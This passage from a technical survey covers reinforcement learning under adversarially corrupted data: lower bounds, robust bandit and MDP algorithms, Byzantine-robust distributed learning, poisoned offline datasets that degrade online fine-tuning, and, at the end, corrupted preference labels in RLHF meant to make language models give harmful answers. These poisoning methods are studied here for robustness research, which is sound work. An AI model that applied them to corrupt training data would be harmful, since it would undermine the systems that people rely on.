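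- **Corrupted world:** Action 1 pays 0, and the adversary changed all 500 of its rewards to 1, which is 5 per cent of the data.

The learner sees the same data in both worlds, so it must take action 1 with the same probability q in both. Action 1 is right in the clean world and wrong in the corrupted one, and the wrong action loses 0.5 in either world. The learner's expected loss is therefore 0.5(1 − q) in the clean world and 0.5q in the corrupted one, so it is at least 0.25 in one of them. A larger dataset does not help, because the adversary could change every sample of action 1. With ten million samples in total, that would mean changing 500,000.

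The theorem covers every learner whose suboptimality goes to zero on clean data whenever the relative condition number κ is finite. In the clean world, κ is 1/0.05 = 20 for the best policy, so with enough data such a learner has to choose action 1. In the corrupted world, the data cover the best policy much better (κ = 1/0.95, or about 1.05), but the learner still loses 0.5. Zhang and colleagues construct such a problem for every ε up to 1/2, and the learner loses at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/4. The result is probabilistic because the number of samples of action 1 is random and may exceed the adversary's budget.

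The same argument applies when the adversary can falsify only some of the rare action's samples. With 1 per cent corruption, it can change 100 of action 1's 500 rewards and raise their average from 0.4 to 0.6. A learner that treats the data as clean then loses 0.1.

A learner that knows ε still can't tell whether its data are clean or corrupted. With ε set to 0.05, the one-step pessimism bonus √(ε/ν) is 1 for action 1 and 0.23 for action 2, where ν is an action's share of the data. The scores are 0 and 0.27, so the learner takes action 2. If the data are in fact clean, this choice loses 0.5. That loss is consistent with the learner's guarantee relative to action 1, which is of order √(κε) and is vacuous here because √(κε) is 1. With ε set to 0, the learner takes action 1. The theorem rules out a single learner that has both the clean guarantee and the robust one.

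### Trying each action half the time

An online learner can take each action 5,000 times. In the corrupted world, the adversary's 500 changes can now raise the average reward of action 1 from 0 to at most 0.1, compared with an average of 1 in the clean world. The learner can therefore choose correctly in both worlds without knowing ε.

More generally, if two actions are sampled equally often and rewards lie between 0 and 1, corrupting a fraction ε of the data changes the difference between the two averages by at most 2ε. A learner that picks the action with the higher average therefore loses at most 2ε plus sampling error. In this example, that bound is about 0.1 instead of 0.5.

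An offline learner would do as well as the online learner if its dataset contained 5,000 samples of each action. Full coverage also allows robust value iteration to work without being given ε. In this example, the online learner does better because it can create the coverage that the dataset lacks.

Sampling evenly provides coverage but lowers reward. The learner takes the worse action 5,000 times, so its regret is 2,500 in either world. To reduce this regret, it has to stop sampling evenly at some point. If it stops after 1,000 rounds, the adversary can use all 500 changes on action 1, which leaves the learner in the same position as the offline learner. How soon it can safely stop depends on C, which the learner isn't given.

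### Layers with different tolerances

Lykouris and colleagues handle an unknown amount of corruption by running about log₂T learners in parallel, called layers, each with a different tolerance for corruption. Layer ℓ receives the data from roughly one episode in 2^ℓ. If the adversary corrupts C episodes, a layer with 2^ℓ ≥ C receives at most one of them on average. With C = 100, for example, layer 7 receives about one episode in 128, which includes about 0.8 corrupted episodes on average. Layer 3 receives one in eight, including about 12 corrupted episodes.

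Each layer's bonus allows for a small number of corrupted episodes in its own data. This number grows only logarithmically with ℓ and is about 10 for layer 7 at a 5 per cent chance of failure. The more tolerant layers therefore have valid confidence intervals but little data. The less tolerant layers learn faster, but corruption may make their confidence intervals invalid.

The more tolerant layers restrict the actions available to the others. Before each episode, the most tolerant layer computes an upper and a lower bound on the value of every action in every state. In each state, it removes any action whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound, and passes the remaining actions to the next layer down. That layer does the same with the actions it receives. Each layer chooses optimistically from its own set, taking the action with the highest upper bound. This avoids the exponential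 amount of data needed when actions are sampled evenly over several steps.

In problems with several steps, a less tolerant layer may keep visiting a state that the more tolerant layers never reach, so they have no data to correct it there. Lykouris and colleagues therefore let the algorithm switch layers in the middle of an episode. At every step, a more tolerant layer takes over with a small probability, starting from the state the less tolerant one has reached.

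Each layer also computes a bound from the data of all episodes, with a bonus that allows for 2^ℓ corrupted episodes, and uses the tighter of this bound and the one from its own data. It needs the pooled data because an optimistic learner stops taking a bad action without ever collecting enough data to show that it is bad.

The resulting regret is of order (1+C)√T + C², ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the problem's size. C multiplies √T because the layer that can correct the others receives only about one episode in C, so it needs about C times as long to detect their mistakes. For a million episodes and C = 100, the bound is about 111,000, compared with 1,100 for √T + C. The (1+C)√T + C² bound becomes useless when C reaches about √T.

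If the best actions are clearly better than the rest, a measure of the gaps between them that does not grow with T can replace √T. For linear MDPs, C² also multiplies √T.

### Treating each guess as a model

Wei and colleagues obtain a regret bound in which the amount of corruption, C, is added to the other terms instead of multiplying them. They start with an algorithm that works when it knows a bound on C, such as the optimistic algorithm UCBVI with a wider bonus. They run several copies of it, each with a different guess of C, and treat the guesses as competing models. A lower guess lets a copy learn faster and with less regret, but it risks underestimating the corruption.

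For T = 1,000,000 episodes, the guesses at the amount of corruption start at 2^10 = 1,024, which is about √T, and double up to about a million. Lower guesses are unnecessary because the target regret already includes a √T term. In each episode, the algorithm picks one copy at random, choosing the copy with the lowest guess with probability 1/2, the next with probability 1/4, the next with probability 1/8, and so on.

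With these probabilities, every copy adds about the same amount of regret for protection against corruption. The copy designed for 4,096 units of corruption acts in an eighth of the episodes, so it is exposed to only about an eighth of the corruption and has to tolerate about 512 units. The copy designed for 1,024 units is exposed to half the corruption and also has to tolerate 512. Running all the copies therefore increases regret by only a logarithmic factor compared with running one.

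### One round of balancing

Suppose the learner is a van firm choosing between a highway worth 0.8 and a back road worth 0.9, and the amount of corruption, C, is 3,000. In one episode, the algorithm draws the copy that uses 4,096 as its estimate of C. That copy chooses the back road, the van makes the trip, and only that copy updates its estimates. The algorithm then compares the copies' records.

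After 100,000 episodes, the false rewards have caused the copies with guesses of 1,024 and 2,048 to settle on the highway. The records of two copies are as follows.

| Guess | Share of episodes | Episodes | Average observed reward | Total reward | Total divided by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1/2 | 50,000 | 0.80 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| 4,096 | 1/8 | 12,500 | 0.87 | 10,875 | 87,000 |

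Dividing by the share estimates what each copy would have earned if it had acted in every episode. The copy with the lower guess is 7,000 behind. Its regret guarantee accounts for part of this difference. Without constants and logarithms, the guarantee is √n + 512 after n episodes. With n = 50,000, dividing this by the copy's share of 0.5 gives (√50,000 + 512)/0.5, or about 1,470.

The test also allows √(100,000 × 8) + 512 × 8, or about 4,990, for chance and corruption in the other copy's record. The two allowances total about 6,460, which is less than 7,000, so the copy with the lower guess has done worse than would be possible if its guess were right.

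The algorithm discards that copy and restarts with 2,048 as the lowest guess. If this guess also fails the test, the lowest guess becomes 4,096, which exceeds the true C. Wei and colleagues prove that the test is then unlikely to discard any more copies. Before the first restart, the two misled copies lose 0.1 in each of 75,000 episodes, for a total of 7,500, which is a small multiple of C.

The test compares only the reward collected, so it doesn't have to identify false rewards or estimate C. A copy whose guess of C is too low can stay as long as it collects enough reward. This is harmless because the final bound is on regret, not on the accuracy of the guess.

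In tabular problems where the adversary can corrupt both rewards and transitions, the method's regret is of order √T + C up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of episodes and C is the total corruption. A learner that knows C achieves the same order. In linear MDPs, the method achieves √T + C with a computationally inefficient base algorithm and √((1+C)T) with an efficient one.

A more elaborate version has regret of order min(1/Δ, √T) + C, where Δ is the difference in value between the best and second-best policies. It identifies a likely best policy, then plays it most of the time while occasionally testing the alternatives. The improvement is largely theoretical, because with the constants in the proof and Δ = 0.1, the 1/Δ bound is smaller than the √T bound only after more than a billion episodes.

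Liu and colleagues apply the same balancing to linear bandits. Their learner is not given C∞, the sum of the largest change planned in each round, and achieves regret of order d√T + √d·C∞ with one extra logarithmic factor. They note that *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (2024) extended the idea to problems where the true rewards also change.

### Algorithms built for changing rewards

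Some algorithms adapt to unknown corruption because their guarantees don't require rewards to come from a fixed distribution. For K separate actions, the EXP3 family of algorithms has regret of order √(KT) even if an adversary chooses new rewards in every round. Under corruption, this guarantee applies to the observed rewards. Measuring regret with the true rewards instead adds at most 2C∞, so the true regret is at most of order √(KT) + 2C∞. The algorithm does not use C∞.

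This argument requires a weak adversary because the best action's observed total includes the rewards planned for it in rounds when the learner chose another action. C∞ counts the adversary's planned changes to those rewards, but C does not.

Best-of-both-worlds algorithms have regret of order √T when rewards change adversarially and only log T when rewards come from a fixed distribution, and they don't need to be told which case applies. Wei and colleagues list a 2021 result of this kind for tabular MDPs, with regret min(G, √T) + C, where G measures the gaps between actions and is no larger than 1/Δ. This improves on Wei and colleagues' own bound when only the rewards are corrupted, but the result does not allow for corrupted transitions.

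The 2026 paper *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* has the same restriction, and its bound of order √T + 2C requires no estimate of C. Schlisselberg and colleagues do let an adversary alter transitions, but their 2026 bound does not apply here because they treat the altered transitions as real.

### When the adversary sees the action

The layers and the balanced copies both depend on a random draw that the adversary can't see in advance. In the van example, the misled copies always choose the highway, so an adversary that sees the back road chosen knows that a copy with a higher guess is acting. It can save its budget of 3,000 for those episodes, but the copy with a guess of 4,096 is prepared for only 512.

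No other use of randomness fully solves this problem. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that if a learner's regret on clean data is at most R, a strong adversary with a budget of 2R can make the learner's regret grow linearly with T. The result holds even with two actions, provided R is at most T/16.

Reversing the corruption in the example with 10,000 samples shows why. Suppose that without corruption, action 1 has reward 0 and action 2 has reward 0.5, and the learner guarantees a regret of at most 250 over 10,000 rounds. It can then take action 1 at most 500 times. Now suppose action 1 has reward 1, but the adversary changes the reward to 0 whenever the learner takes it. The learner observes the same rewards as before, so it again takes action 1 at most 500 times. The total corruption is therefore at most 500, while the learner loses 0.5 in each of at least 9,500 rounds, for a regret of at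 least 4,750.

To have low regret on clean data, the learner must therefore rarely take the action that looks worse, so its dataset has thin coverage of that action. The adversary can exploit this in the same way as thin coverage in an offline dataset. The smaller the clean regret, the less corruption the adversary needs. If the clean regret is only logarithmic in T, a logarithmic amount of corruption is enough to cause linear regret. Wang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can have regret of the form log T + C, or even log T plus a fixed power of C, against a strong adversary when C is unknown. Such bounds do exist against a weak adversary.

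The same argument limits learners with clean regret of order √T. A corruption budget of about √T can make their regret linear, so in a bound of the form √T + f(C), f(C) must be about T when C is √T, which makes it at least of order C². More generally, Wang and colleagues show that in a bound of T^α + C^β, with α between 1/2 and 1, β must be at least 1/α. For example, if clean regret is T^(2/3), the corruption term can fall from C² to C^1.5.

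### Lowering the allowance over time

Bogunovic et al. and Wang et al. reach the C² rate with phased elimination, in which the learner assumes less corruption as the phases double in length. In Wang et al.'s version, for K separate actions, the assumed amount starts at √T/K and later halves in every phase. Because early phases are short, a few false rewards could change their averages a lot, so the learner eliminates an action only when the evidence is very strong.

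Once the allowance falls below C, the adversary can make the learner eliminate the best action. The allowance is below C only in about the last log₂C phases, each of which has at least about T/C rounds. In a phase of L rounds, false rewards can remove the best action only if another surviving action is within about 2CK/L of it. The loss over the remaining rounds is therefore at most about T × 2CK/(T/C) = 2KC², and the total regret is of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors.

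With two actions, a million rounds and C = 64, the allowance falls below C when phases have about 15,600 rounds. The extra loss is then at most about 0.016 per round, or 16,400 in total, compared with about 1,400 for the clean term √(KT).

Bogunovic and colleagues tested their version with 50 actions, five features, 40,000 rounds and C = 150. They started the attack when the allowance fell below C. By the end, the robust algorithm's average regret was similar to that of two standard algorithms, LinUCB and Thompson sampling. In the worst two of ten runs, however, the standard algorithms' regret kept growing linearly, while the robust algorithm's regret levelled off.

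### A single guess does as well

Liu and colleagues point out a much simpler way to get regret of order √T + C². The learner runs an algorithm that needs a bound on C and sets the bound to √T. If C is at most √T, the regret is of order √T. If C is larger, the regret can be as large as T, which is then less than C².

Bogunovic and colleagues left open whether regret has to rise above the clean rate when C lies between T^(1/4) and √T, where their bound is above that rate. Fixing the guess at about √T improves on the C² bound in this range by keeping the regret at order √T, ignoring logarithms and the dimension.

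With K separate actions and T rounds, a learner that allows for a total corruption of Ĉ has regret of order √(KT) + KĈ, as long as the actual corruption C is at most Ĉ. The following table uses K = 2 and T = 1,000,000 and omits constants and logarithms. The last column is twice the regret bound. According to Bogunovic and colleagues, a strong adversary with that budget can force linear regret.

| Allowance Ĉ | Regret bound while C ≤ Ĉ | Budget that can force linear regret |
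|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 707 | 2,800 | 5,700 |
| 10,000 | 21,400 | 42,800 |

An allowance of √(T/K), or 707, only doubles the clean regret. Beyond that, regret grows almost in proportion to the allowance, even if no attack takes place. For C = 64, the bound with an allowance of 707 is 2,800, much lower than the 16,400 or more for the shrinking allowance. In general, an allowance of T^α gives regret of order T^α + C^(1/α), which matches the limit of Wang and colleagues for every α between 1/2 and 1. An allowance fixed in advance is therefore enough for a worst-case guarantee against a strong adversary.

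Wang and colleagues also balance copies with different guesses of C and obtain bounds of order √(KC)·T^(2/3) and KC√T. Each has the best possible dependence on C for a bound in which C multiplies a power of T. However, a single copy that allows for corruption of T^(2/3) has regret of order K·T^(2/3) for every C up to T^(2/3), which is lower than √(KC)·T^(2/3) when C exceeds K.

In linear contextual bandits, He and colleagues prove nearly optimal regret for both known and unknown C. The lower bound is much higher when C is unknown, so regret can be much higher in that case and still count as nearly optimal.

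A fixed allowance also works for MDPs with corrupted transitions. Replacing C with an allowance of √(dT) makes the two terms equal in CR-LSVI-UCB's regret bound, √(H²d³T) + dHC. For 20 features and a million episodes, this protects against a total corruption of about 4,500, or an average of 0.0045 per episode. If the adversary corrupts a constant fraction of episodes, the total corruption will eventually exceed any allowance of this order as the number of episodes grows.

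The table below compares the regret bounds for unknown C, showing only their dependence on T and C. For the layers, C is the number of corrupted episodes. For the other methods, it is the weak or strong measure of total corruption.

| Method | Adversary | Corrupted transitions? | Regret | Example with T = 1,000,000 and C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers (Lykouris and colleagues) | Weak | Yes | (1+C)√T + C² | 111,000 |
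| Balanced copies (Wei and colleagues), tabular | Weak | Yes | √T + C | 1,100 |
| Policy optimization (2026) | Weak | No | √T + C | 1,100 |
| Shrinking allowance (Wang and colleagues) | Strong | One-step problems only | √T + C² | 11,000 |
| Single guess of √T (Liu and colleagues) | Strong | If the base algorithm allows them | √T if C ≤ √T, otherwise up to T | 1,000 |

### When the problem itself provides coverage

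A learner can avoid the lower bound if changes in its environment lead it to try different actions. Bogunovic and colleagues study a contextual bandit in which each action's features change a little at random in every round. Their learner fits ordinary least squares to past rewards and takes the action with the highest estimated reward, without deliberate exploration.

If the random changes are large enough, the chosen actions cover every direction in feature space. After t rounds, the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of their feature matrices is at least about λ₀t, where λ₀ measures the diversity of the features. False rewards with a total size of C can then move the estimate by at most C/(λ₀t). Adding this up over T rounds gives C·log T/λ₀, so the regret is of order (√(dT) + C·log T)/λ₀, up to logarithms in the first term. This bound holds even though the learner doesn't know C and the adversary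 sees every action.

This does not contradict the lower bound, which uses two fixed actions that the learner can keep apart. It is the online counterpart of full coverage in an offline dataset, and the guarantee similarly weakens as λ₀ approaches zero. In simulations with 25 actions, 5,000 rounds and C = 50, regret under the strongest attacks was still rising linearly at the end when the features had no random changes, but had nearly levelled off when the random changes were large.

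Bogunovic and colleagues also used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, offering the learner 30 random films out of 1,682 in each round. The greedy learner recovered from attacks with C = 150 over 20,000 rounds, even without added randomness. The researchers do not claim that their attacks were the strongest possible.

### Low regret or a good final policy

The lower bound for strong adversaries applies to learners that must have low regret on clean data. A learner that only has to output a good policy doesn't need low regret. With K actions, it can take each one T/K times and output the one with the highest average reward. A total corruption of C changes the difference between any two averages by at most KC/T, or Kε if ε = C/T. The chosen action is therefore suboptimal by at most about Kε plus a sampling error of order √(K/T).

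This holds against a strong adversary even when the learner doesn't know ε, and Kε is of the same order as the lower bound on the final error. In one-step problems, the online learner therefore keeps its full advantage over an offline learner whose dataset has poor coverage, as long as reward lost during training doesn't count. If it does count, a learner with √T regret on clean data can suffer linear regret when a strong adversary may corrupt more than about √T in total. The learner can tolerate more corruption only by accepting higher regret on clean data.

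Sampling evenly is harder over several steps, because the learner must first reach the states that matter. Natural policy gradient adapts to an unknown ε only if a reset distribution covers those states. The balanced copies of Wei and colleagues need no reset distribution, but their guarantee assumes a weak adversary. Neither method handles a strong adversary that corrupts an unknown constant fraction of episodes when the learner has no reset distribution.

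## Data from several sources, and datasets followed by interaction

Many practical learners fall between the purely online and purely offline settings. A firm may combine data from many sites, some of which send false data, or start from an old dataset and then collect more data itself. When the learner knows which site sent each record, the error from corruption can shrink to zero as data accumulate, even if a constant share of the sites send false data. There are experiments on learning from a corrupted dataset followed by interaction, but hardly any theory.

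### One false source among ten

Suppose ten depots each send the van firm 1,000 records of back-road trips. Each reward is 0 or 1, and the true average is 0.9, but one depot falsely reports 1,000 zeros. If the firm mixes the records and discards their origin, the average falls to 0.81. The mixture looks like honest data from a road with a true average of 0.81, so no calculation can recover the true value. A hundred times as many records from every depot would leave the same error of 0.09.

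If the firm keeps the depot labels, it sees nine averages close to 0.9 and one of 0. The adversary still controls 10 per cent of the records, but they are all in one depot's batch. To influence the result, the false depot must report an average that an honest depot could produce by chance, and the range of such averages narrows as the batches grow.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an estimator called COW. ("Byzantine" is the usual term in distributed computing for machines that may send anything at all.) There are m sources, of which a share ε is false, and source j sends n_j records. The noise in an honest record has size σ, which is at most 0.5 for rewards between 0 and 1, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. COW works as follows:

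1. Compute each source's average and a confidence interval of σ√(2 ln(2m/δ)/n_j) on either side of it.
2. Find the largest group of sources whose intervals all share a common point.
3. Reduce every batch size above the (2εm+1)-th largest to that size.
4. Average the group's averages, weighted by these reduced sizes.

With δ = 0.05, the intervals in the example extend 0.055 on either side. If the nine honest averages are all 0.9, the false depot stays in the group only if it reports at least 0.79, so it can shift the combined average by at most 0.011. With 100,000 records per depot, the largest possible shift is 0.0011.

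A false depot could also misreport how much data it has. If it sends ten records, its interval is wide and it can report an average as low as 0.30, but its weight is so small that the result moves by less than 0.001. If it sends a million records, its interval is narrow, so its average must be within about 0.056 of the others. Without step 3, those records would make up 99 per cent of the total and move the result by almost 0.056. Step 3 counts the batch as 1,000 records, which reduces the shift to 0.006.

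For equal batches of n records, the error of COW is of order

(σ/√n)·(1/√m + ε),

ignoring logarithms. The best possible error for m unlabelled records has the same form without the division by √n. In effect, each source's average is a single data point whose noise has shrunk by a factor of √n.

Source labels also protect rare state-action pairs, which the adversary exploits in the dε lower bound of Zhang and colleagues. With ten labelled depots, the adversary controls at most one of the ten averages for any pair, however rare.

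### When labels help less

The benefit depends on how many records each source sends. Suppose 10 per cent of the sources are false and the firm has 10,000 records in total. The factor ε/√n is about 0.003 with ten sources of 1,000 records each. It rises to about 0.03 with 1,000 sources of ten records each, and to 0.1 with 10,000 sources of one record each, where labels give no benefit. Recruiting more sources reduces the sampling error but not the corruption term, which falls only if each honest source sends more records.

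The honest sources must also contain no corrupted records. An adversary that can alter 1 per cent of the records at every depot can shift all ten averages in the same direction, and comparing depots does not reveal the shift. Chen and colleagues allow for small errors in honest records, but these errors add a term to the error bound that does not shrink with more data.

Step 3 also wastes honest data. Suppose one honest depot has a million records, eight others have 100 each, and the false depot also sends a million. If the two large batches disagree slightly, the only way to tell which is right is to compare them with the 800 records from the small depots, which are too few to reliably detect a difference below about 0.02. Chen and colleagues prove that every estimator has this problem, with an error at least of order 1/√N, where N is the total number of records in the smallest (1−2ε)m honest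 batches.

In reinforcement learning, batches normally differ in size because some agents visit a given state far more often than others. Earlier estimators for data from several sources mostly assumed batches of similar size. A trimmed mean, for example, discards the highest and lowest batch averages and weights the rest equally, whether they come from one record or 10,000.

### The same estimator online and offline

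Chen and colleagues use COW in an online and an offline algorithm, for the same tabular problem and the same kind of adversary. Each algorithm works backwards from the last step. For every state-action pair, each source sends its number of visits and its average of the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. COW combines these into one estimate and returns a bound on the error. The online algorithm, Byzan-UCBVI, adds this bound to the estimate as a bonus, and the offline algorithm, Byzan-PEVI, subtracts it as a penalty.

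Online, a central server sends the same policy to all m agents, and each runs K episodes. An agent asks for a new policy only when its visit count for some state, action and step has doubled, so the number of updates grows only logarithmically with K. False agents could ask constantly, but the server ignores an agent that has used up its quota of requests. The total regret of the honest agents is of order

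(1 + ε√m)·H²S√(AmK),

ignoring logarithms. With ten agents and one liar, ε√m is 0.32, so the false agent raises the bound by about a third. With 1,000 agents and 100 liars, ε√m is 3.2, and the bound is about four times the one for honest agents. The √(mK) rate is optimal when ε is at most 1/√m, although the other factors exceed the best clean-data rate by √(SH).

The following table compares this regret, divided by the number of episodes, with the offline suboptimality bound. In the offline setting, each source supplies K records per step, and the sources cover each pair equally. κ is the comparator's relative condition number, computed here from the honest data.

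| | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling term | H²S√A / √(mK) | H²√(κS) / √(mK) |
| Corruption term | H²S√A · ε/√K | H²√(κS) · ε/√K |
| Term for missing coverage | None | 2Hp |
| Comparator | Best policy | Any deterministic policy |
| Share of false sources allowed | Just under 1/3 | Below 1/3 |

In both columns, the corruption term is ε√m times the sampling term, so in this comparison control over data collection does not change how the error depends on the share of false sources. The two bounds are equal if the offline data are spread evenly over all SA pairs and the comparator always visits the same pair, because κ is then SA and √(κS) equals S√A. If the data follow the comparator exactly, κ is 1 and the offline bound is smaller by a factor of √(SA).

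Control over data collection does improve coverage. The quantity p is the expected number of steps per episode at which the comparator visits a state-action pair that too few honest sources cover. COW needs data on a pair from 2εm+1 sources, or three in the example, so that one corrupted source cannot outvote the others. If only two depots have ever used the back road, the offline algorithm gives that road a value of zero, however many records those depots supply. An online server can send vans from every depot along the back road.

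The online server also keeps the batch sizes similar. All honest agents follow the same policy, so their visit counts for any often-visited pair soon differ by at most a factor of 2. In the offline setting, one honest depot may have 90 records for a pair while the other eight have one each. COW then counts only nine of the 98 honest records, which makes the offline bound about 3.3 times larger.

### How much of the corruption term is unavoidable

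Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, prove that some error of order ε/√T always remains when a share ε of many agents is false and each agent has T samples. They consider a single state-action pair whose rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Suppose two possible mean rewards differ by about εσ/√T. An honest agent's average reward has standard deviation σ/√T, so this difference shifts the average by only about ε standard deviations. The distribution of an honest agent's data then changes by about ε, which is small enough for the false agents to hide the difference. With 1,000 rewards per agent, σ = 0.5 and one agent in ten false, the hidden difference is about 0.0016, ignoring constants.

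Their algorithm almost matches this limit. In each round, the server sends out its current action values, and the agents average many samples before they reply. The server then applies a trimmed mean and makes a single update. Without logarithms and factors of the discount γ, the error in the estimated action values is of order

1/√(λNT) + ε/√(λT),

where N is the number of agents and λ is the frequency of the least visited pair. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, have √ε instead of ε in a simpler model where every agent can sample every pair at will. At ε = 0.01, the newer corruption term is ten times smaller. The lower bound does not contain λ, but Maity and Mitra conjecture that it should.

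Each agent here follows its own fixed policy. The corruption term vanishes without online control because the server has labelled batches that keep growing. Coverage still matters, since the guarantee requires that fewer than half of the agents able to observe each state-action pair are false. With a million samples per agent, 100 state-action pairs and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the guarantee also requires at least 49 agents, so it would not cover the ten depots.

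### What interaction adds to an honest dataset

A learner that starts from a dataset and then interacts, often called a hybrid learner, can concentrate its exploration on what the dataset lacks. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, work out how much data this saves when all records are honest. Let u be the share of the best policy's visits that the dataset is allowed to miss. C(u) is then κ for the best policy, computed over the remaining pairs only. For a target suboptimality α, the learner needs

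- at least H³S·C(u)/α² episodes in total, and
- at least H³SA·min(Hu, 1)/α² of them online,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Suppose S = 100, A = 10, H = 10 and α = 0.1, and that with u = 0.001 the ratio C(u) is 2. Pure online learning takes about 100 million episodes. The hybrid learner takes 20 million, of which only one million have to be online. If the dataset contains no records at all of the missing pairs, C(0) is infinite and the offline guarantee fails completely.

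The algorithm first estimates where different policies lead and which pairs the dataset covers. It then collects new data with two exploration policies, one that imitates the dataset and one that visits pairs the dataset covers poorly. Then it runs a pessimistic offline algorithm on the combined data. It does not need to know u, but the guarantee holds only when both datasets are quite large.

Interaction can also improve the rate itself in linear MDPs. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, a 2025 paper on hybrid learning, describes an earlier result that reduces the leading term from 1/α² to 1/α^(8/5). For α = 0.01, the term drops from 10,000 to about 1,600, ignoring other factors. The result assumes good offline coverage and a limited number of online samples.

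### False records in the starting dataset

These savings come from trusting the dataset where it appears to have good coverage. In the van firm's log, for example, 100 false zeros among the 500 back-road rewards lower that route's average to 0.7, below the highway's 0.8. A learner that pools the log with new data and takes the route with the higher average never tries the back road. Even if it were forced to, it would need more than 500 new back-road trips to raise the pooled average above 0.8. Ignoring constants, about 100 trips on each route would be enough without the log to tell the back road's true average of 0.9 from the highway's 0.8.

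Falsely high rewards do less lasting harm. If the adversary instead invents 100 perfect trips on a third route that is really worth 0.5, the learner takes that route, and the route's average falls. After about 26 mornings, the average is below the back road's 0.9 and the learner stops using the route.

Testing an offline policy before further training can miss damage from corrupted data, because the test score depends only on the actions the policy takes, while further training also relies on the estimated values of other actions. In *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, Yu, Kang and Zhang showed that false rewards in a small part of a dataset can leave the offline policy performing about as well as one trained on clean data, yet cause a sharp drop once online training begins. This happened in four simulated environments, with no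 corruption during the online phase.

Yu and colleagues expect the learner to recover eventually if it can keep collecting clean data. The damage is therefore the reward it loses before then, which could be serious for a system that drives a car or chooses medical treatment.

### Experiments with corruption in both phases

In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025), He, Ye and colleagues tested learners whose offline and online data were both corrupted. They used the D4RL datasets for three simulated robots and added random errors to one element of the data at a time, in 30 per cent of the offline records. Online, they corrupted data with probability 0.5. The robot's interaction itself was clean, and the online errors entered only when the learner stored the results for training.

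RPEX, the method of He, Ye and colleagues, builds on policy expansion (PEX), which freezes the offline policy and trains a second one alongside it. At each step both policies propose an action, and the learner favours the one with the higher estimated value. They found that corrupted data make the offline policy assign small probabilities to many poor actions. This hardly affects offline tests, in which the policy always takes its most probable action, but it wastes samples during exploration. RPEX therefore adds a large penalty for a proposed action that looks worse than average and is rarely chosen by its policy.

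The table averages the reported scores over the three robots, with five random seeds each. All methods start from the same offline policies, trained with RIQL, and an expert scores 100.

| Corrupted element | Before interaction | RIQL continued | RIQL with PEX | RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 43.4 | 22.5 | 30.8 | 42.0 |
| Actions | 68.4 | 64.8 | 90.9 | 103.1 |
| Rewards | 66.1 | 69.8 | 83.0 | 91.6 |
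| Next states | 55.5 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| Average | 58.4 | 54.9 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

RPEX scored highest of these methods in 11 of the 12 tests. When the researchers started from ordinary IQL, the average score rose from 44.5 before interaction to 50.3 with continued IQL, 53.5 with PEX and 59.1 with RPEX.

Interaction did not always help. With corrupted states, all three RIQL-based methods ended with a lower average than before interaction, although RPEX's fell only slightly. Simply continuing RIQL also lowered the overall average. With corrupted next states, the three methods differed by only about two points.

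The errors in these tests were random. In a smaller test on the Hopper robot, with three seeds and adversarial changes to the next states during online interaction, RPEX again did best. Larger errors did more damage. On the Walker2d robot, with errors in next states twice as large and the online rate lowered to 0.3, PEX's score fell from 80 before interaction to 37.6 afterward, and RPEX's fell to 77.8.

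RPEX also used different settings for different kinds of corruption. It made more updates per step for corrupted actions and extracted its policy differently for corrupted states, so someone who doesn't know which element is corrupted could not choose the settings this way. The study did not compare these methods with a learner that starts online without a dataset, so its results do not show whether a corrupted dataset reduces the number of online samples needed, or by how much.

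### The missing theory

He, Ye and colleagues show that the selection rule in RPEX maximises a particular objective, but they do not bound the number of samples it needs. No one appears to have published such a bound for any learner that starts from an adversarially corrupted dataset and then interacts with an MDP.

The closest results concern simpler problems. *Online Bandits with (Biased) Offline Data* (2024) proves tight regret bounds for one-step problems with possibly biased offline data, and names online MDPs as a possible extension. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) studies bandits that learn online after an attack on their offline data. For tabular MDPs, *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) considers shifted transition dynamics rather than an adversary that picks individual records to falsify.

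A hybrid learner can always discard its dataset and rely on an online guarantee, so corrupted offline records need not make its worst case worse than a purely online learner's. It is not known how much of the sample savings from a clean dataset the learner can keep when a fraction ε of the records is corrupted.

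## Corrupted preference labels in offline and online training of language models

Developers often train language models on human judgements of which of two responses is better, because people find it easier to compare responses than to give each one a numerical reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). False labels can come from careless annotators or someone who wants the model to give harmful answers. An offline learner receives a stored set of comparisons, while an online learner generates new responses with its current model and asks for labels on them. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) proves suboptimality bounds for both learners under the same model of corruption.

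### From labels to rewards

Each record contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response y has an unknown reward r(y), and an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability

e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(y′)) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the van firm trains a chatbot to answer customers whose parcels are late. If a response with a new delivery time has reward 1 and a bare apology has reward 0, annotators prefer the first about 73 per cent of the time. That percentage would be the same if the rewards were 6 and 5, because it depends only on the difference between them.

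Large reward differences are hard to measure from preference labels. If the rewards differ by 5, the better response wins 99.3 per cent of clean comparisons. An adversary that controls 1 per cent of the labels can lower this to 98.3 per cent, which corresponds to a difference of 4.1. If the two responses are equally good, the same adversary can create an apparent difference of only 0.02. The guarantees therefore contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

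### Fitting a policy directly

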